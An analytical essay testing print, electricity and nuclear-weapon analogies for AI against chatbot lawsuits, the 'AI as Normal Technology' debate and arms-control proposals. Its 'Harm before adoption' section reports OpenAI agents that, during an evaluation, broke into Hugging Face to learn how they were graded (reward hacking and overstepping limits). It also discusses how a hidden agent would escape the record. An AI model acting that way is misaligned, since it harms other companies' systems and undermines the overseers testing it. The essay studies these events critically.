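Time spent may not be the right thing to limit. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (October 2026) reported a suit by parents whose lawyers include the Social Media Victims Law Center. The parents allege that Mathias used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, that over the next three months it led him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism, and that it alerted nobody when he asked directly about ending his life. No court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, a rule about responding to a crisis addresses the problem more directly than a two-hour limit does. The family also wants OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent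 party has verified that ChatGPT is safe, which nobody required of social media.

Time limits make even less sense for agents, because an agent that works while its user sleeps adds nothing to anyone's screen time.

FIRE prefers to compare chatbots to video games. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, and rejected the idea that interactivity made games legally different from books or films. FIRE accepts that a toymaker should answer for a choking hazard, but says that regulating physical hazards is different from suppressing speech. Courts have been facing roughly the question of whether a chatbot is more like a toy or a book.

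### Libraries, newspapers and Section 230

American courts had a similar problem with the early internet and also compared it to older media. In 1991 a federal court in New York compared the online service CompuServe to a library or newsstand, which is not expected to check everything it stocks. In 1995 a state court there treated a rival service, Prodigy, as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened messages and had likened itself to a newspaper. Together, the rulings meant that a company could reduce its legal risk by not trying to remove harmful posts.

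Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars anyone from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A year later, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court compared internet users to town criers and pamphleteers, and declined to limit them to the weaker free-speech protection that broadcasters have. Because Congress wrote much the same idea as the newsstand comparison into law, that idea outlasted CompuServe, and the law still protects companies that now choose what billions of people see.

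Section 230 fits chatbots rather badly. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information is a provider of it, and a chatbot composes its own replies. In a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the statute's protection for this reason. A company could answer that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, which is roughly the view of Farrell and colleagues. But the model loses information in rearranging it, and an injured person may have no earlier author to sue instead.

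### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the best-known First Amendment case about chatbots, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that he started using the app shortly after turning 14, and that it misrepresented itself as a real person and even a lover.

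The company defended itself by analogy, citing earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reported. Its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference".

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of the case to continue. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to a report carried by the Free Speech Center, and she said that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count. According to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, she asked how Character.AI resembled other media and did not accept resemblance alone as enough. People speak to one another through video game characters, and she was not convinced that a chatbot communicates in a similar way. Her approach is very close to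 Gentner's rule that an analogy should rest on shared relations and not on surface likeness.

Conway found that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted by Law360. A missing age check seems to be a defect, and a character's opinions seem to be expressions. A character's claim to be a real person is harder to classify, because the chatbot says it but the company could have designed the chatbot not to.

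She also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but *Reason* points out that the company would first have to show that the output was protected speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, finds the arrangement odd, since the company's own role is unclear if it claims to be neither listener nor publisher.

Much of the argument was about intent. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that a model's output is not speech because statistical methods produce it without human intent. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*, the company replied that the output was "pure speech" and that the court did not need to look for intent. The cultural-technology argument could help either side. Shalizi's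 description of a model without beliefs or desires resembles the clinic's argument, but the comparison with print suggests strong protection, since courts protect print more firmly than almost anything else.

In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE cited the printing press in urging a higher court to step in, arguing that courts have traditionally protected new media as strongly as old ones. FIRE also warned that early rulings on a new medium can become "defaults" for decades. The history of film supports this warning, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1915 that showing films was a business and not protected expression, and did not reverse that ruling until 1952.

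Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative is for the government to decide what AI systems may say. Such government control is a serious worry with chatbots, but the line between speech and conduct is harder to draw for agents, because the same words can be either. A command that deletes a folder is only text in a chatbot's reply, but an agent's software may run it immediately.

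The parties in *Garcia* settled before the court decided whether the output was speech, and the same question has now come up in litigation against OpenAI. Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued the company in federal court, and one widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In October, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reported her argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. A week later OpenAI argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). By 25 November the plaintiffs had amended their claims and OpenAI was again asking the court to dismiss them, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

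Eight state attorneys general have taken another route. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October, alleging that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. A court might be able to decide the marketing claim without first deciding what a chatbot is, because that claim concerns what OpenAI told its customers.

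## Electricity: AI as a general-purpose technology

Comparing AI with electricity rather than print shifts attention from what AI systems communicate to how fast they spread. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy and that people improve and adapt as it spreads. The best-known recent case for putting AI in this group is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades, which would leave time to deal with its dangers. The history of electricity gives good support to their prediction of profound but slow economic change. Their claim that there would be time to deal with the dangers also assumes that AI does its harm mainly after people have adopted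 it.

### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David, who studied why electric power did so little for American productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, usually under the ceiling, and belts carried power from it to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, whether or not that suited the work. The shaft had to keep turning even if only one machine was in use.

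Many factory owners began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor. They gained little, because they kept the same shaft, belts and layout. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. Machines could then stand almost anywhere, so owners could arrange them in the order the work required, as on a production line.

This often required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still ran well had little reason to pay for one. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in different industries had to experiment. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, and owners therefore also had to change how they hired and trained people.

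David published his account in 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. American productivity growth picked up a few years later, which counts in favour of the comparison, although a single success is weak evidence.

In Gentner's terms, the causal relation that carries over from this history is that the gains from a technology come only after people have reorganized their work around it. That relation depends much more on firms than on electricity, so there is good reason to expect it to hold for AI too.

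### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so the word doesn't mean minor. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction, and a recommendation. The recommendation includes treating AI as a tool that people can keep control of.

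Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion spreads the use of those products through society. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. The table sets his examples beside the corresponding steps in a factory.

| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI |
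|---|---|---|
| Invention | The dynamo and the electric motor | Large language models |
| Innovation | Motors suited to factory work | A code editor with AI built in |
| Early adoption | Owners replace the steam engine but keep the shaft | Individuals use AI to make simple apps |
| Adaptation | Firms rebuild factories around the production line | Extreme personalization of software |

Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. A company can release a better model to millions of people in a day, but a hospital needs longer to retrain its staff or change its liability rules.

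Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits are strictest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that a complex model can fail in ways that testing does not reveal.

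One example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis that a doctor had already spotted.

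Regulation slows adoption further, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can and must add rules as new dangerous uses appear. They point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden stock market fall in which automated trading probably played a part. It led to new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Both examples are only partly reassuring, because hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when its failures came to light, and the new circuit breakers came after the crash.

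### Time to adapt

Since nobody can predict all the risks of a new technology, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better tools for defending computer networks. They oppose "nonproliferation", the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licences and export controls. They think this concentrates power and leaves too many products dependent on the same few models.

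They acknowledge that publishing models for anyone to use would increase competition and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

The whole approach depends on the claim that serious harm from AI will arrive slowly enough for people to respond. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes benefits and risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development" and concludes that the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant to AI's impacts. If harm comes through adoption, and adoption is slow where the stakes are high, then serious harm should also arrive slowly.

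Electricity fits this claim well. A dynamo on Edison's workbench could shock someone standing next to it, but electricity could start house fires across town only after customers had their homes wired.

Even if all harm did require adoption, slow adoption would be weaker reassurance than it sounds, because productivity is an average and accidents are not. If a share s of firms adopt a technology and each becomes more productive by g, the economy gains roughly s × g, which is small when s is small. But if n firms use it and each has an independent chance p of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is

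1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a thousand firms using AI each run an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a serious accident, the chance that at least one has such an accident is about 63%, even though a thousand firms would barely affect national productivity figures. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that one accident is not a catastrophe and that regulators learn from small accidents, which is a good reply as long as the early accidents are small.

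### How fast AI is spreading

The essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Because most used it infrequently, they spent only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours using it, for an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The second range is a quarter of the first, so the estimate in effect assumes that AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive.

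The same survey found that people adopted generative AI faster than personal computers, which had reached 20% of adults three years after their mass-market launch. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this comparison because personal computers were expensive, while opening a chatbot costs almost nothing.

In September 2025 they returned to the subject in their newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology. Their complaint was that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people can have access to a capability without using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023.

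These figures are good evidence about 2024 and 2025, but the field moves quickly, so they can't show that adoption is still slow. A 2026 essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, reports that some companies now write very little code by hand and that the coding agent Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. This counts against the original essay, which treated application code as something people would largely keep writing by hand. Still, writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor state their position in the title of a June 2026 essay, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

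The critic also argues that social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off in years, are better comparisons than the personal computer. Surveys of adults probably also miss the heaviest use, because software often calls on a model without anyone opening a chatbot. As agents spread, the hours that people spend with AI become a worse measure of how much work it does, because an agent may run for hours on one instruction.

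None of this has changed Narayanan's overall forecast. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Mounk, he still expected the transformation to take decades, because so many things have to go right before a better model produces a useful result.

### Whether electricity is the right reference class

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that institutions may be slow to take up AI, but argues that this reflects the institutions and doesn't make AI normal. It argues that a technology that eventually does much of people's thinking for them could change human life more than electricity did, however long that takes. Earlier technologies helped people act on their decisions, according to the paper, while AI can make some of the decisions for them.

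Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of reference classes. They reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk partly because there is no useful set of similar past events to draw on, as there is for car accidents. Yet they use past technologies as a reference class for the speed of AI's diffusion. Both positions can be defended, since the speed of adoption depends heavily on people and organizations, which have changed much less than the technology. But this defence covers only half of their argument, because the history of electricity offers some evidence about how long a factory takes to reorganize and very little about what an AI system might do in the meantime.

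They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either 0% or 100%, and further measurement settled which. The critic thinks nuclear war is a closer comparison, because the danger depends on choices people have not yet made. Both comparisons seem partly right. Research can show whether a particular system cheats on its tests, but not what a company will connect that system to next year.

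*AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before the Knight essay by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, raises another objection. It predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Electricity has no equivalent, since dynamos could not improve their own design.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such self-improvement would not remove bottlenecks outside the system, such as the need to learn from real use or to change an organization. A model can't shorten a clinical trial by redesigning itself. They admit in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. In August 2026 they published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, whose subtitle describes its evidence as early and drawn from two case studies.

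Some of their other predictions are easier to test. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The critic considers both predictions nearly refuted. On forecasting, the Forecasting Research Institute has projected that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That would come close to refuting Narayanan and Kapoor, but not quite, because they were predicting how AI would compare with teams of forecasters using simple software. On persuasion, the critic cites a study in which GPT-4 usually beat people in one-to-one debates when it had personal information about its opponent. Losing a debate does the loser little harm, so the study does not test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests.

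### The word "normal"

Much of the argument is about the label "normal". Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels rather abnormal. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for a gradual path to systems that can replace people in much of what they do. The education writer Watters (2026) objects to the word on different grounds in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on critical perspectives on AI in education.

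Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the word "normal" may have misled some readers, and say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They noticed that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and many people found the model disappointing. This puzzled them, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities improve quickly. Readers seem to have taken "normal" to mean "not very good", which is a plausible case of a framing effect, though nobody has tested it.

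### The statement of common ground

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if someone built and deployed such a system within the next decade, things would not be normal at all.

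They disagree about how likely that is. Kokotajlo gave a median date of 2030 for strong AGI, and his *AI 2027* co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, and think building it would require a long period of real-world feedback.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both thought AI systems might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 yet still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. Both want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that rapid, secret improvement inside an AI company would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. This fits awkwardly with the original claim that the speed of development is not directly relevant, because a secret system could be dangerous before it had any customers.

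One prediction in the two sides' statement has held up poorly. They expected that before strong AGI, AI would mostly work as a tool and would be unable to operate autonomously for long periods. By the summer of 2026, companies had agents that could carry out long tasks on their own but still made mistakes that no competent employee would make. The two sides had agreed about weak tools and strong AGI but said much less about systems in between.

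They also draw different conclusions about policy. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor reports that the group's plan includes cooperation between the United States and China on a temporary pause in frontier research. The group wants governments to gain time through an agreement, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to provide that time.

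### Harm before adoption

The hardest case for the claim about timing came in 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents in an evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how the test was grading them. Unlike the dynamo on Edison's workbench, an agent with a network connection can damage another company's systems before any customer adopts it.

The original essay relied on testing to catch this sort of behaviour. Its example was a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and tries to steal them. The robot's makers would shut it down and redesign it, so nobody would ever trust it with anything important. This assumes that failing a test does no harm, but at Hugging Face the harm happened during the test.

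Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected market forces to help, since badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying. That pressure is weaker before a system has buyers. They had also predicted that agents trained to maximize a single score over a long task would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. These agents were effective enough to do damage, which OpenAI's investigators blamed on extreme persistence and "reward hacking", in which a system finds an unintended way to score well (Olson, 2026, *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*).

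Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged much of this in September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They said they had also underestimated how uneven progress would be, and therefore how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity.

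They now emphasize control more, that is, restrictions outside the model, such as limits on what it can reach. They think extra money spent on control would achieve more than extra money spent on alignment, which changes the model itself. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, but that more capable agents will need better ones. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

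They maintain that events support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. This view has some merit, since a small break-in that leads to public anger and better security is much like the early accidents from which regulators of other technologies learned.

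But the evidence has a selection effect, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in the record. We would therefore expect to see a run of clumsy incidents whether or not there were also skilful ones.

An early warning also helps only if someone acts on it. Narayanan and Kapoor call it an open question whether companies will change, and treat the answer as a test of their framework. The first evidence is not encouraging. Olson writes that OpenAI spotted warning signs months before the attack and failed to act on them, which, if true, means the company had time to adapt and did not use it.

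## Nuclear weapons: AI as a strategic danger

Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Foreign Policy* that AI is more like nuclear weapons than electricity, because both pose systemic risks and both had early years of brinkmanship and weak institutions. The heads of AI companies often make the same comparison. According to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, Elon Musk has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Sam Altman of OpenAI frequently mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, when asked how governments could regulate AI.

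The comparison with nuclear weapons fits rivalry between governments fairly well, but it is much less useful for an AI system that acts without orders, because a nuclear weapon does nothing until someone uses it.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" or "atoms for peace", then followed up the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history or theory. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or discussed the comparison without really engaging with a nuclear case. The remaining works fell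 into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear precedents | A lesson that researchers draw for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a technology | Scientists' attempts at secrecy; the Baruch Plan of 1946 | Secrets leak, and rivals reject a plan that makes one country's lead permanent |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence; the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | States may hold back if each can damage the other's AI projects |
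| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA; missile treaties | Hardware is easier to inspect than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Rules for nuclear power stations | Developers should have to show that certain risks stay below a set level |

Critics usually object that AI is too different from nuclear weapons because it is software, private companies build it, and it has uses in almost every industry. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even without a close likeness because it provides a vocabulary and warnings about what fails, and makes ambitious policies easier to imagine.

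The vocabulary is the easiest part of the nuclear analogy to defend. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* describes the AI race using games that Cold War strategists used to think about the bomb. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither talks than if both do. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who gives up on the other gets only a rabbit. For two countries deciding whether to slow down AI development, the best choice depends on which game describes their situation.

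| Game | Best reply if the rival slows down | Best reply if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race | Race |
| Chicken | Race | Slow down |
| Stag Hunt | Slow down | Race |

Hatz is right that the vocabulary can be applied to AI, since none of it is specific to nuclear weapons. But nuclear history can't settle which game describes AI, and the answer affects what an agreement would need. In a Stag Hunt, inspections could be enough, because each side wants to slow down as long as it knows the other is doing so. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would race even if it knew the other had stopped, so a treaty would also need penalties. Kluth quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", which sounds like the reasoning of a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

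Some researchers have adapted the nuclear vocabulary. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a race for a patent. In this model, spending more on safety can increase overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

The warnings depend more on the similarity between AI and nuclear weapons than Hatz suggests. The Baruch Plan would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson that China would reject a similar plan for AI is still an inference from one case to another, though a reasonable one, because it depends on how governments react to unequal terms and not on physics. Hatz also counts it as a useful lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. But such a lesson comes mostly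 from knowledge of AI, since someone could work out that software is hard to inspect without ever having heard of the IAEA.

Nuclear history can help people imagine options for governing AI. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and governments later discussed it seriously. This precedent is useful even if AI barely resembles the bomb, but it suggests that governments consider such ideas mainly during a crisis.

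How Hatz selected the works also makes her finding less surprising, since researchers who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write a paper drawing lessons from it. Officials are often less careful than researchers. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, according to War on the Rocks, a national security website.

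### Counting uranium and counting chips

Several proposals for controlling AI copy the IAEA or the NPT. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has held up the IAEA as an example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the same company, suggested allowing powerful chips only in countries that regulate AI adequately. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, would have member countries regulate advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep essential inputs from nonmembers.

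These proposals assume that inspectors could find something in AI to count, as they do in a nuclear plant. There, the operator keeps records of plutonium and enriched uranium, and inspectors check them by weighing containers, taking samples and examining seals. They then compare the records with what is actually there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

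If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and has 82 kg left, then 8 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. Small discrepancies are normal because measurements are imperfect, so inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain a gap.

This works because the material takes large, expensive facilities to produce, gives off radiation that instruments can detect, and can't be in two places at once.

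Advanced computing chips share some of these properties. They are physical objects that few companies can make, and data centres full of them use a great deal of power. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues base the case for "compute governance", the control of AI through computing hardware, on these features. A chip gives off no telltale radiation, so a hidden one is harder to find. Still, Mauricio Baker, who studied how nuclear treaties are verified, concluded that checking an AI treaty might become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on hardware and developed the methods in advance.

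Plutonium ends up inside the bomb, so a limit on plutonium limits the number of bombs. Chips, however, do not become part of an AI model. They calculate its weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine what it does. When training ends, the weights are saved as a file and the chips can be used to train another model. Counting someone's chips therefore gives an upper limit on how many large models they can train, but little information about which ones they have.

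The inspectors' equation does not work at all for a model's weights. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the inventory 8 kg short, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so the records still balance. A company can also publish weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot get every copy back. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

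Controls on chips can still be useful after a model is stolen, because anyone who has it needs chips to run it, though many fewer than its developer needed to train it. Running thousands of agents at once takes many more chips than running one, so a shortage of chips could limit the damage.

Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain amount of computation. Data centres would keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Neither country would have to stop such runs, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

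Daley cites the 1963 nuclear test ban as a discouraging precedent for inspecting AI. The Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspections also gave each side a chance to spy on the other. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. AI inspections would carry the same risk of spying, and Daley argues that better technology could make it worse. An AI system that is good at spotting an undeclared training run in a data centre's records may also be good at extracting the owner's secrets from them.

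Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to tell whether an AI model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it did not ban and which looked the same from outside. The missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No instrument can identify a dangerous AI model in a comparable way. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these models, but their methods do not yet produce results that experts on both sides would have to accept.

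### From assured destruction to assured malfunction

Some people have tried to adapt nuclear deterrence, rather than nuclear inspection, to AI. Under mutual assured destruction, each country refrains from a large nuclear attack because it expects devastating retaliation. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains, this requires each country to have weapons that would survive the other's first strike.

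In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and called their version mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, the expectation that rivals would sabotage the project should deter a country from trying to gain sole control of such a system. Hatz considers MAIM a good example of how nuclear concepts can help people think about AI.

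The adaptation reverses an important part of the original. Mutual assured destruction is stable because neither side can destroy the other's weapons, while MAIM is stable only if each side can destroy the other's project. It also replaces retaliation after an attack with sabotage before one. For MAIM to work, at least five things have to be true:

1. Each country fears a rival's superintelligence enough to risk a confrontation over it.
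2. It can tell that the rival is making a serious attempt while there is still time to act.
3. It knows what to sabotage, and the sabotage would work.
4. The rival knows all this, and expects to be stopped.
5. Sabotage would not start a war that both sides fear even more.

The second condition probably matters most. Suppose a country gains V if its attempt succeeds and loses C if rivals stop it, and that rivals notice and stop it with probability q. The attempt isn't worthwhile if

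(1 − q)V < qC, or in other words q > V / (V + C).

With nuclear weapons, the loss, C, is the destruction of the country. If C is 99 times as large as the gain, V, a chance of retaliation just above 1% should be enough to deter an attack. Under MAIM, the loss may be a damaged data centre and a few months of work. If V and C are equal, rivals need a better than even chance of stopping the attempt. If V is nine times C, they need more than 90%. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work under much more doubt than MAIM can. Governments don't calculate this precisely, but a leader who believes that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance will not be deterred by the risk of losing a data centre.

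Rivals may not be able to see each other's progress very well. If sabotage works 80% of the time but rivals notice an attempt early enough in only half of cases, q is 40%, which is too low even when V and C are equal. The fourth condition then fails too, because the country making the attempt has good reason to think it will get away with it. Poor visibility could also lead a nervous government to attack a data centre that was only running a shopping service, because from outside it looks much like one that is training a secret model. Satellites helped each side see what the other had during the Cold War, but satellite photographs of a data centre don't show which programs it is running.

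An agreement like Daley's could help by giving both sides better information, but the leading country might not want one. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. A country that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to let its rival monitor its work. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* notes that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only about four years, which is some evidence against expecting a permanent lead. The comparison may not hold, though, because advanced AI might help its owner design its successor, which an atomic bomb could not do.

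### Danger without an order

Even a perfect system of deterrence would only influence governments. MAIM gives them a reason not to build a powerful AI system, but it does nothing about a company that builds one for ordinary commercial reasons and then loses control of it.

The nuclear comparison probably misleads a risk assessment most through the questions it prompts. People who start from nuclear weapons tend to ask who has the weapon, who may order its use, and what would happen if they did. These are good questions about a bomb, and the September 2026 War on the Rocks essay uses them to make a reasonable point about AI companies. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president, and Congress can impeach one. The head of an AI company can also make decisions that affect millions of people, but isn't chosen by voters.

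The essay concludes that "surety", the American military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, looks much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. It contrasts armed forces, which guard the weapons and build in systems to prevent unauthorized use, with AI companies, which make money by spreading their models widely. It also cites the break-in at Hugging Face.

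That conclusion seems right, but the comparison obscures part of the reason. Surety mostly protects a weapon from accidents and unauthorized people. At Hugging Face, OpenAI had started the test itself and nobody had stolen its agents, so an assessor who asked only about custody and orders could have found nothing wrong. An agent is also harder to lock down than a warhead because it can look for ways around the lock.

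Defenders of the analogy can fairly answer that nuclear thinking has always included loss of control. Kluth recalls that the strategist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither could credibly threaten to start a fire on purpose, but either could make an accident more likely. Several such accidents nearly happened during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In one case, a Soviet submarine almost fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. A large literature also covers accidents at nuclear power stations, such as Three Mile Island.

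In the weapons cases, though, people still made the choices, even when frightened or badly informed. Kluth concedes that the metaphors break down once AI models become players themselves, because the prisoners, drivers and hunters in them all stood for people dealing with a technology.

Comparing AI with a nuclear attack also encourages people to look for a single decisive event. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, instead compares AI with nuclear winter, whose damage spreads unpredictably through connected systems. On that view, a run of small failures in networks, markets or public information could deserve as much attention as one disaster. It is unclear how strongly the nuclear comparison affects actual assessments, because the claim that it shapes people's reasoning is an argument, not an experimental result.

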